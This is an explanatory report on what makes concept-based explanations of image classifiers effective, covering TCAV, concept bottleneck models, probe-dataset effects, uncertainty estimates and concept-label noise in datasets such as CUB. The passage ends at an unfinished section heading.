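# What determines how effective concept-based explanations are for machine learning models

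## What are concept-based explanations, and what would make one effective?

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine learning model's output in terms of concepts. A concept is a property that people have words for and that an input either has or lacks. For example, a photograph may contain a bed, or a restaurant review may mention the food. Under the definition in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), a human decides what a concept means. The approach belongs to explainable AI, the branch of research that tries to make the workings of models understandable to people. Most work on concept-based explanations so far concerns models that classify images.

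*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example. A network that classifies photographs by type of scene labelled one "bedroom", and the explanation is a weighted sum: +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table, +1.3 for sky, −1.3 for a sofa, and so on through 37 concepts. The list of concepts that an explanation may use is its concept set. To find the weights, the researchers ran the trained network on a probe dataset, a collection of photographs in which people had already marked the objects, and looked for the weighted sum that best reproduced the network's predictions. This weighted sum is a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the original one.

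It is a little odd that sky counts in favour of a bedroom, though perhaps it is visible through the window. To judge whether the network computes anything like this sum, we need some idea of what happens inside a network.

### Layers, activations and the trouble with heatmaps

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, the colour values of its pixels, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, using weights learned in training, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The results are the layer's activations, and they become the inputs to the next layer. A layer with 500 neurons turns every picture into 500 activations, which can be treated as one point in a 500-dimensional space. The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

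Training adjusts a network's weights to make its answers more accurate. It doesn't label the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes, but they still contain information about properties people recognise. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, found that a simple classifier could identify colours from the activations throughout a network, and could identify objects and people more accurately from the later layers than from the early ones.

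People had usually explained image classifiers with heatmaps, also called saliency maps. The simplest kind takes the score for a class, such as "cat", and computes its derivative with respect to each pixel, which measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in that pixel. Pixels with a large derivative appear bright.

A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a prediction, but the viewer has to interpret why it mattered. If a cat's ears light up, the network may have used their shape, their fur or an edge against the background. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) criticizes such methods for often finding the influential region without describing the evidence in it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists questions people would rather ask, such as whether the concept "human" mattered to a prediction or which of two concepts mattered more. Each heatmap also covers only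 one picture. Kim and colleagues imagine two cat pictures, with the ears highlighted more strongly in one heatmap than in the other, and ask how important ears are to the class "cat". Answering that would require looking through many heatmaps.

Worse, some heatmaps hardly depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first. A map that reflects what the network learned should change substantially, but the maps from two well-known methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, showed no change. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, so the problem doesn't affect every method. But a viewer can't easily tell the good maps from the bad by looking, because both can show a plausible outline of the object. An edge detector, which uses no model or training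 data, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

Kim and colleagues tested whether people could tell from heatmaps what a network relied on. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into the image, sometimes the right word and sometimes a wrong one. They then removed the captions and checked whether accuracy held up, which showed whether a network relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people studied heatmaps and rated how much the picture and the caption had each mattered. They picked the right one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as often very confident when wrong as when right.

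### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues instead proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). This method is post hoc, meaning that it explains an already trained model without changing it. For example, it can test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras.

1. The analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second pile of random photographs. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.
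2. The trained network processes both piles, and the analyst records the activations at one chosen layer. Every photograph is now a point in that layer's space.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the striped points from the random ones with a flat boundary. The arrow at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector v.
4. For each zebra photograph x, the analyst computes how the zebra score h changes when the activations a(x) move a tiny step along v. In symbols, S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v, a directional derivative. If S(x) is positive, a push towards "striped" raises the zebra score.
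5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. With 90 positives out of 100 photographs, it is 0.9.

The score depends only on the sign of S(x), so it measures how consistently a concept raises the model's output for a class, but not by how much. A concept that slightly raises the zebra output in every photograph scores 1.0, the same as a concept that dominates the prediction.

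Step 3 produces a boundary, and therefore an arrow, for any two sets of photographs, even random ones, so the arrow may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the procedure with fresh random photographs, typically 500 times, and keeping the concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5, the value expected if the direction has no systematic relation to the class. In one layer of the network GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test, so they discarded it.

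Many of the results that passed the test fit common sense, such as red mattering for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Others are more useful. The concept "arms" mattered for dumbbells, which agrees with earlier pictures generated from the network, where an arm came attached to the dumbbell. "Female" mattered for aprons. In the caption experiment, the TCAV scores closely tracked whether the network had used the picture or the caption. This is a good result for the method, but not a direct comparison with heatmaps, because the fifty participants weren't asked to interpret TCAV scores.

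Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. For the mildest grade, the model was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up, and it often graded mild cases one step too high. The doctor who reviewed the result said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight, but TCAV has no way to do that.

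### Concept bottleneck models

The other basic design puts the concepts inside the model, where a user can get at them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as

y = f(g(x)).

Here x is the input and g is the concept detector, which outputs one score per concept. The label predictor f turns those scores into the answer y. The detector is usually a backbone, a large and often pretrained network that turns pixels into features, followed by a small layer that computes the concept scores from those features. The label predictor is often a single linear layer. The concept scores are called a "bottleneck" because they are the only information f receives about the input. The idea dates back to at least 2009, when researchers built face and animal recognisers on named attributes. Neural networks trained directly from pixels to answers later became more accurate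 than those recognisers.

Suppose a small model tells two sparrow species, A and B, apart by three concepts. The numbers are invented. The label predictor multiplies each concept score by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and answers A if the total is above zero. For one photograph the detector misses the stripes on the bird's chest:

| | Weight towards A | Detector's score | Contribution | Score after correction | Contribution after correction |
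|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| White throat | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −2.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Constant | | | −1.5 | | −1.5 |
| Total | | | −0.7 | | 2.0 |

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−total), converts the total into a probability. A total of −0.7 gives species A a probability of 33%, so the model answers B. If a user who can see the stripes sets the stripes score to 1, the total rises to 2.0, the probability of A rises to 88%, and the model's answer changes to A. Replacing a predicted concept value and recomputing the answer is called an intervention. Its effect depends on both the concept's weight and the size of the mistake. Correcting "white throat" from 0.9 to 1 would have changed the total by only 0.1.

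The scores in the table are soft concepts, which the model passes to the label predictor as graded values. A model with hard concepts rounds each score to yes or no before passing it on, which here would make the first total −0.5 and leave the answer at B.

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes two checks a doctor might make when using such a model for melanoma, a skin cancer. She could check whether the image really shows the streaks that the detector reports, and whether streaks raise the predicted probability of melanoma, as they should. A TCAV score helps only with the second check, and it does so for a whole class of images at once.

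Koh and colleagues defined two measures that nearly all later work reports. Concept accuracy is how often g predicts the concepts correctly, and task accuracy is how often f(g(x)) predicts the answer correctly. In classifying 200 bird species, an ordinary network was wrong 17.5% of the time and the best bottleneck model 19.9%. In grading arthritis on knee X-rays, using ten clinical signs as concepts, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network. Bottleneck models also predicted the bird concepts more accurately, with an error of about 3%, compared with about 9% for a linear classifier applied to the ordinary network's activations.

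Every example in the training set must have concept labels as well as the answer. The concepts must also be nearly complete, meaning that their true values are almost enough to determine the answer. Otherwise, the label predictor will lack information it needs. Developers can train g and f separately, one after the other, or together, and the choice affects the result.

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes how concepts are used from where they come from. A model may use concepts to make its predictions, or researchers may use them to analyse a trained model. In either case, people may specify the concepts or an algorithm may discover them without labels.

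### The image datasets behind the evidence

A handful of image collections supply most of the experimental results, mainly because few collections have concept labels at all.

CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as bill shape and wing colour. Skirzyński and colleagues found it in 72 of the 123 papers on concept bottleneck models that they surveyed. The second most common dataset, AwA2, appeared in 22 papers and has 37,322 photographs of animals with 85 attributes such as "stripes". Most experiments on CUB use a cleaned version. According to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), researchers take a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs are labelled "black wing", every crow gets that label. They then drop attributes found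 in fewer than ten species, which leaves 112.

Places365 is a collection of scene photographs in 365 classes, such as bedrooms and corn fields. Researchers usually use it to train the model they want to explain, and take the concepts from another dataset, most often Broden. *Network Dissection* (2017) introduced Broden by merging several image collections, mostly labeled pixel by pixel. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black". *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counts 1,197 such labels. Two parts of Broden are also often used on their own as probe datasets. These are ADE20k, with 19,733 images in Ramaswamy and colleagues' version, and Pascal, with 10,103.

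Pascal-Part, which is part of the Broden dataset, outlines the parts of objects in the Pascal photographs. PartImageNet does the same for photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers. Researchers can use these outlines to check whether the score for "leg" depends on the area of the image that shows the leg.

### Four goals that come apart

People have wanted at least four things from concept explanations: sound concepts, faithfulness to the model, task accuracy, and some benefit to the person reading them. Documented cases show that a method can achieve any one of these and still fail at another.

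A concept is sound when its score measures what its name describes. The score for "striped chest" should be high for birds with striped chests and low for the rest, and it should depend on the chest, not on the reeds behind the bird. This last requirement is called grounding. Accurate concepts don't guarantee a correct prediction. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, the models whose label predictor had learned from the true concept labels got only 3.4% of concept values wrong (although accuracy alone can't establish grounding). They still named the wrong species 24.0% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. An accurate concept also may not play any part in the model's computation. Koh and colleagues point out that even when a linear classifier can read "narrow joint space" from an ordinary network's activations, it is hard to test whether this affects the arthritis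 grade.

That second failure is one of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output. A bottleneck model with a linear label predictor gives an exact explanation of the step from concepts to answer, because the sum in the sparrow table is the computation. The explanation can still mislead if the concept scores don't measure what their names suggest. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced the concept scores of such models back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful there. If the "striped chest" score responds to something else, the explanation correctly shows how the model combined the scores but mislabels what it combined. Newer models can have this problem too. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested five designs on CUB, PartImageNet and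 Pascal-Part and found that high concept and task accuracy can coexist with weak grounding and with leakage, where the scores carry information about the answer beyond the true concept values.

Task accuracy is the easiest goal to measure but the worst guide to whether a model meets the others. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) studied models that keep a trained backbone frozen and add only a concept layer and a new label predictor. The test images showed simple objects with a known shape, colour and texture, so the correct rule from concepts to class was also known. One model had learned its concepts from images that looked quite different, such as abstract patterns for "striped". It classified the test images with 100% accuracy, but this fell to 21% when the researchers replaced its label predictor with the correct rule.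 The same change reduced accuracy from 100% to 4% in another model, which had learned from concept labels supplied by an automatic object detector. Blind guessing would give about 3%. In both cases the label predictor had learned to get the right class from scores that didn't match the concepts they were named after.

The same study took this to its limit by filling the concept layer with random directions, which have no meaning whatever. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, models with real concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random ones. Given enough random directions, the scores preserve most of the information in the activations, and a label predictor can work with that. (Schmalwasser and colleagues call the match between score and concept "faithfulness". In the terms used above it is soundness.)

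An explanation benefits users if they do something better with it than without it, such as classifying more accurately or spotting the model's mistakes. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with 705 people in total. In one, participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent with the help of a concept bottleneck model that was 92.3% accurate on its test set. Participants got 76% right unaided, 81% with the model's answer alone, and 83% with the concepts added. The two-point difference from adding concepts was not statistically significant, and most of the improvement seems to have come from the model's answer.

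The concepts helped more in the other study, which used two species of sparrow and six concepts. Unaided participants scored 73%, those who saw only the model's answer scored 79%, and those who could also see and change the concepts scored 83%. Among the roughly two-thirds of this last group who changed at least one concept, the score was 86%, significantly higher than with the answer alone, though people who bother to change concepts may simply be more careful. These participants mostly corrected the explanation, changing 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. The concepts were not fully sound, and they were useful partly because people could see the errors by looking at the bird.

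## How much do the chosen concepts and example images shape the explanation?

An analyst chooses which concepts an explanation can mention and which images it is based on. Both choices can change the explanation a great deal, even when the model stays the same. The result can also be hard to check. The claim that a classifier recognises hockey arenas by their grandstands summarises its behaviour over thousands of images that the reader never sees, so it is much harder to check than whether a bird in a photo has a striped chest.

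### One classifier, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues took a single network, a ResNet18 trained to recognise the scenes in Places365, and explained it twice, once with ADE20k as the probe dataset and once with Pascal. Their simplest method was the surrogate from the bedroom example, fitted with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero and keeps the explanation short. These concepts received the largest weights:

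| Scene class | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

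The dog in the corn field probably comes from the photographs, since dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. The two datasets also frame bedrooms differently. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room around it, while ADE20k's show whole rooms.

Both columns may be accurate for their own images. If the Pascal photographs that the network labels as corn fields often contain dogs, then "dog" helps to predict the network's output on Pascal, even if the network doesn't respond to dogs. The weights describe a correlation that may not hold for other photographs.

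The researchers also tested two methods that look inside the network. One of them, *Network Dissection*, gives concept labels to individual neurons. It marks the image areas where a neuron is most active and compares them with the areas that people labelled with each concept. The score for each concept is the overlap between the two sets of areas divided by the total area they cover. The neuron gets the label of the highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04. 123 neurons received a label with both datasets, and the two labels were very different for 60 of them (the paper's supplement counts 69). For example, neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

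Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which could explain why their labels differ between datasets. But Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the threshold for both of their concepts. The count of 69 is probably a little high, because it includes two neurons labelled "car" with one dataset and "bus" with the other, and one that went from "sea" to "boat". ADE20k also seems to use "autobus" where Pascal has "bus", so a neuron could respond strongly to buses and still score zero for "bus" on ADE20k. The mismatch between "pool table" and "horse" is harder to explain in these ways.

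For TCAV, the researchers compared the concept activation vectors themselves, using 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the images in each dataset. The vectors detected their concepts well, scoring an image with the concept above one without it 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. But the two datasets' vectors for the same concept were close to perpendicular on average, with a mean cosine similarity below 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For "rock", the similarity was −0.024.

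Two vectors at right angles can detect the same thing because these spaces have hundreds of dimensions, and images hardly differ along some of them. A classifier's vector can tilt a long way in those dimensions with almost no loss of accuracy. The tilt does matter for TCAV, which measures how the class score changes along the whole vector. So a vector that detects rocks accurately can still be a poor test of whether rocks matter to the model.

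### Must a concept be easier to learn than the class?

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network first learned to detect beds and then used them to recognise bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that this is hard to believe if beds are more difficult to learn than bedrooms. To test this, they ran the probe images through a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier for each concept to the network's activations.

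The researchers measured success by average precision. They ranked all the images by the classifier's score for a concept. At each image that shows the concept, they calculated what share of the images ranked up to that point show it, and then averaged these shares. Common concepts would have an unfair advantage, so they normalised the results as if every concept were as rare as a class, which is one image in 365 for scenes and one in 200 for birds.

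The median Broden concept scored 7.6%, against 37.5% for the scene classes. The gap was much wider on CUB, where the concepts scored 2.3% and the bird species scored 65.9%.

The explanations tested did not draw only on the easier concepts. The researchers explained ten scene classes with interpretable basis decomposition, which splits a prediction into contributions from concept vectors. For every class, at least one of the five most important concepts was harder to learn than the class itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and its five concepts all scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). For "water park" (38.3%), roller coaster (73.0%) and hot tub (59.1%) were both easier to learn than the class.

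Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can only be correct if its concepts are easily learnable. This seems too strict, because a model can combine many weak clues into a strong one. Suppose nine independent clues each point to the right one of two classes 70% of the time. A majority vote is then right 90% of the time, so the class is easier to get right than any of the clues it depends on. A network may also use a concept in a form that a linear classifier can't read from its last layers. (For the scenes, the researchers tried activations from a network trained on Places365 and saw no significant difference, which answers part of this worry.)

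The measurements also make concepts look worse than they are. On CUB, the species scores come from a concept bottleneck model trained on birds, while the concept scores come from a linear classifier on top of a network trained only on ImageNet. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models got about 3% of the concept labels wrong. The normalisation also has a large effect. A detector might find 90% of the images with white throats and wrongly flag 3% of the rest. If 30% of the birds have white throats, 93% of the images it flags are correct. Recalculated as if only one bird in 200 had a white throat, the figure drops to 13%. This is a fair way to compare a concept with a species, but a poor guide to how often the detector is right on actual photographs. Rare concepts also leave the classifier few examples to learn from, and when a label is missing, a correct detection is counted as an error.

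Low learnability is better treated as a warning. If a classifier can barely detect screen doors from the activations, a large weight on "screen door" may reflect something that often appears with them.

### Putting error bars on importance

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, introduce U-ACE (uncertainty-aware concept explanations), a method that keeps the doubtful concepts and estimates how uncertain each one is. A toy network that sorts plain coloured images illustrates its purpose. Red and green belong to one class, blue and white to the other, and the network saw all four colours equally often in training.

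A probe dataset with no red images provides no evidence about how much red matters. Most of the methods tested still gave red an importance score, and it differed from green's. A reader would wrongly conclude that the network treats the two colours differently.

Long concept lists cause a different problem, because an irrelevant concept is more likely to outrank a relevant one by chance. Suppose one concept matters and has a weight of 1, while the others are irrelevant and get random weights around zero. If each irrelevant concept has a 1% chance of exceeding 1, the relevant one ranks first 90% of the time with ten irrelevant concepts, 37% of the time with a hundred, and less than 0.1% of the time with 700.

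A concept list can also leave out everything useful. The researchers gave the methods four concepts, including "red or blue" and "blue or red". Each covers one colour from each class, so it can't tell the classes apart. One standard method gave these two concepts weights of −75.4 and +21.9, although they mean the same thing. When two concepts' scores are nearly identical, a regression can fit the tiny accidental differences between them by giving the scores large weights.

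U-ACE works as follows:

1. CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, measures how well each probe image matches the name of a concept. Call this match cos θ.
2. The method searches the explained model's activations for a direction whose scores follow CLIP's across the probe dataset. Call the quality of the best fit cos α, where 1 is perfect.
3. Each image gets a concept score m = cos θ cos α and a margin of error s = sin θ sin α. If the model encodes the concept well, α is near zero, so m is close to CLIP's score and s almost vanishes. If it encodes the concept badly, m shrinks and s grows.
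4. The method fits a weighted sum of the m values to the model's class score, with a stronger penalty on concepts whose average margin is large. It returns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight.

In a simplified setting, the estimated importance of a concept is

v = (u · w) / (u · u + λσ²),

where u is the concept's average vector, w is the direction that determines the class score, σ² is the noise in the concept vector, and λ sets how heavily noise counts. Without λσ², this is the average that an ordinary regression would give. With it, noisy concepts move towards zero. In the colour experiments, U-ACE gave the two useless concepts weights of 0.1 and 0, and when red or green was missing it reported no statistically significant difference between them.

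Piratla and colleagues also repeated the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal, with 730 concepts and 50 scene classes. With concepts ranked by importance on a scale from 0 to 1, changing the dataset moved the important ones by an average of 0.41 for TCAV and 0.19 for U-ACE. U-ACE's smaller shift is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, since a method that pushes uncertain concepts towards zero will give more consistent results whether or not they are right. The researchers judged accuracy by comparing each method with a regression on human concept labels, but that regression also moved by 0.41 between the datasets, so it is an unstable standard.

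The ImageNet test of U-ACE is more convincing. It used 40 object classes for which people had already identified an incidental cue, such as a door in pictures of doormats, and each method searched a list of 2,020 words. U-ACE placed the known cue among its top ten concepts for 25 classes, compared with 22 and 14 for two other methods based on CLIP. But the test didn't count how many of the other top concepts were mistakes, and the error bars leave out the uncertainty that arises when CLIP represents a concept poorly.

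### How stable is a concept activation vector?

Human labels don't remove all the noise from TCAV, because the analyst still has to pick pictures without the concept, usually at random. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the concept activation vector across different sets of random examples falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They found the same pattern for images, tables, text and models that combine images with text.

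The TCAV score often doesn't stabilize in the same way. It is the fraction of pictures for which S(x), the change in the class score along the vector, is positive. If the true value of S(x) is zero for some picture, a better vector brings the estimate closer to zero, but the estimate is still equally likely to be positive or negative. Because all the pictures share one vector, these random signs tend to agree across pictures and don't cancel out. An analyst might get 0.7 in one run, which suggests that the concept matters, and 0.5 in the next, which suggests that it doesn't.

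Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing the random pictures among several vectors and averaging their TCAV scores. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of vectors. Someone who needs the vector itself, for example to remove a bias from a model, should use all the random pictures to compute a single vector.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object that splitting the pictures makes every vector noisier. They keep one vector and replace the yes-or-no count with a graded one, Φ(S(x)/τ), where τ is the standard error of S(x) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A picture whose S(x) is 0.3 standard errors above zero counts as 0.62, and one at three standard errors counts as 0.999. If the errors are normally distributed, this value can be read as the probability that the concept raises the class score for that picture. A less steep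 version of the curve gives the same average as splitting, with no larger variance. Averaging over several vectors is still good advice for anyone who uses the original score. The graded score doesn't measure the size of an effect either, because with enough data even a tiny effect counts as nearly 1.

Using more example images reduces random error, but it doesn't show whether the analyst chose the right kind of image. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the choice of non-concept examples is rather arbitrary and can strongly affect the vector. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found this problem with a melanoma classifier. When they contrasted medical concepts with random skin images, the vectors separated the two groups with only 50 to 65% accuracy. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75% when they instead used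 images in which doctors had marked the concept as absent.

But this changed what the vectors meant. "Regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" are opposites, yet their vectors were now more similar to each other than the regular one was to any other concept's vector, probably because both used the same "absent" images. Each vector seems to have captured something like "has vascular structures". This problem wasn't apparent from the TCAV scores, since many were consistent across layers and irregular structures raised the melanoma score, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that the scores for the medical concepts weren't meaningful with either set of negatives.

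The choice of layer also affects the explanation. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, linear classifiers detected stripes with over 96% accuracy in every layer tested. TCAV scores from one late layer indicated that stripes counted towards "tiger" and "leopard", but scores from earlier layers suggested that the classes weren't sensitive to stripes. Across 16 concepts and 6 classes, Nicolson and colleagues measured how often results from different layers agreed on whether a concept counted for or against a class. The results mostly agreed, but in 14% of cases those from at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. A vector in one layer has no exact counterpart in the next, and *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) reports that the mismatch peaked in the middle layers of the model it examined.

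When concepts are correlated, an explanation can give a high score to one the model doesn't use. Nicolson and colleagues built a dataset of coloured shapes in which only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", TCAV gave high scores to stripes and triangles, but also to red, which was irrelevant to the class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably wasn't relying on colour. The vector for "red" pointed partly towards "triangle". When the researchers trained a network on shapes of every colour, the high score for red disappeared.

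### Choosing a concept set

A concept set should include anything that might separate the classes, even things the model ought to ignore. Nicolson and colleagues added rulers and dark image corners to their list for skin photographs, since a melanoma classifier might have learned to use either. But some concepts are too similar to the predicted class to explain the prediction. Piratla and colleagues removed about 300 scene labels from Broden because it makes little sense to explain one scene by another.

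The right level of detail depends partly on the amount of data. A concept as broad as "red or blue" may fit every class, while a very narrow one may hardly appear in the probe dataset. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived error margins for matching concepts to neurons or to directions such as concept activation vectors. One common measure of the match is the probability that an image with the concept gets a higher activation than one without. For this measure the margin is

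√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) ),

where n is the number of probe images, ρ is the share that show the concept, and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. With 10,000 images and a 5% risk, the margin is about 0.03 for a concept in half the images, 0.14 for one in a hundred, and 0.43 for one in a thousand. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect match scores 1, so the last margin is nearly useless. These are worst-case figures, but they show why a dataset that looks large can be too small for "shiny blue feather". Considering all 1,197 Broden labels at once makes the margins about 1.7 times as wide. Readers have limits as well: most of the 125 people in a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues preferred explanations with 32 concepts or fewer.

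An analyst can check whether a concept is learnable from the activations of the model under study by testing its concept vector on images that weren't used to train the vector. The melanoma case shows that accuracy on this test isn't enough. The analyst can also compare the vectors with one another, since vectors for opposite concepts shouldn't be similar, and repeat the analysis in several layers and with different negative examples.

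Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well the probe dataset matches the training data by erasing the scene classifier's last layer and training a new one to reproduce the original predictions on the probe images. The old layer would have reproduced them perfectly, so any shortfall measures how much information about that layer is missing from the probe images. The new layer matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. A bottleneck model on CUB, where the probe images resemble the training images, reached 89.3%. The new layers could use all of the network's activations, so a surrogate limited to a list of named concepts would be unlikely to do better on the same images.

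## What do concept labels cost, and what happens when they are wrong?

TCAV can work with a few dozen example pictures per concept. A concept bottleneck model needs far more, because someone has to record every concept for every training image. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that if a task has m concepts, the labelling costs m times as much. CUB has 11,788 photographs and 312 attributes, which makes about 3.7 million concept labels, compared with 11,788 species labels.

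In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues describe collecting the labels through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers answered 28 questions about each photograph, and each question covered a group of the 312 attributes, such as the 15 for belly colour. The 3.7 million labels therefore took only about 330,000 questions. Five workers marked the position of each body part, but according to Koh and colleagues, only one worker, who wasn't a bird expert, supplied each attribute label. Wah and colleagues warned that attributes leave more room for error and personal judgement than species names do.

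Medical concepts need specialists, whose time is also limited. For the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues used, two radiologists read the overall arthritis grade and the narrowing of the joint, and a third settled some of their disagreements. Only one radiologist read the bone spurs and other signs, and nobody recorded these for patients whose knees had never reached grade 2. Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis and filled these gaps with zeros, meaning "absent". The signs then couldn't separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so they merged the two grades.

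The expense can pay off. On the knee X-rays, bottleneck models matched the ordinary network's accuracy with many fewer training images. Koh and colleagues also analysed a simplified linear version of the problem, in which the detector and the label predictor learn separately. They compared how far each model's error exceeds the lowest achievable error. With plenty of data, the bottleneck model's excess divided by the ordinary model's is at most

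(σ_Y² · k/d + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where k is the number of concepts, d the number of input values, σ_C² the part of the concepts that the input can't predict, and σ_Y² the part of the answer that the concepts can't predict. Suppose there is one concept for every ten input values and σ_Y² is 1. The ratio is at most 0.18 when σ_C² is 0.1, but the limit rises to 0.55 when σ_C² is 1 and to 0.92 when it is 10. Noisy concepts use up most of the advantage.

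### The datasets researchers have

In their review of 123 papers, Skirzyński and colleagues also checked the ten most common datasets for problems. Some papers used several datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Examples | Concepts | Papers | Noisy labels | Missing labels | Subjective concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | birds | 11,788 | 312 | 72 | yes | yes | yes |
| AwA2 | animals | 37,322 | 85 | 22 | yes | yes | no |
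| CelebA | faces | 202,599 | 40 | 21 | yes | no | yes |
| SkinCon | skin lesions | 3,230 | 48 | 15 | yes | no | yes |
| Derm7pt | skin lesions | 2,022 | 7 | 10 | no | no | yes |
| CheXpert | chest X-rays | 224,316 | 14 | 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| OAI | knee X-rays | 36,369 | 10 | 6 | unknown | yes | no |
| PH2 | skin lesions | 200 | 7 | 4 | no | no | yes |
| CEBaB | restaurant reviews | 15,089 | 4 | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
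| DTD | textures | 5,640 | 47 | 4 | no | no | yes |

Every dataset has at least one of the three problems. The three datasets with neither noise nor gaps (Derm7pt, PH2 and DTD) are among the four smallest, and PH2's 200 images are barely enough to train a model. CUB has all three problems, and well over half of the papers rely on it. When a method does badly on CUB, it is hard to tell whether the method or the labels are the cause.

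### One set of labels per species

Most researchers clean up CUB by majority vote within each species, so that all crows get the same wing colour. This is very effective against careless slips. Most species have 60 photographs, and if workers mislabel 20% of them at random, the majority will be wrong in fewer than one in 100,000 votes.

Voting can't remove a mistake that most workers share, and it can also fail when workers split between similar labels. Koh and colleagues mention birds whose bellies some workers called red and others rufous, a reddish brown. If 45% choose red and 45% choose rufous, neither has a majority, and the species ends up labelled with no belly colour.

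The vote also hides real differences between birds of the same species. A male red-winged blackbird is black with red shoulders, while the female is brown and streaky, but both get the same labels. A bird photographed from behind gets them too, including labels for the belly, which the photograph doesn't show. AwA2 has a similar weakness because its 85 attributes describe 50 kinds of animal, so only 4,250 values cover all 37,322 photographs. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, add that training itself creates errors. Developers usually crop the training images at random, and a crop that cuts off the tail leaves the label "has tail" in place.

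A more serious consequence is that the species now determines every concept label, so a detector could score perfectly by recognising the species and listing its attributes. High concept accuracy on CUB is therefore weak evidence that the detector uses the chest region of the image to predict whether the chest is striped.

### Flipping labels at random

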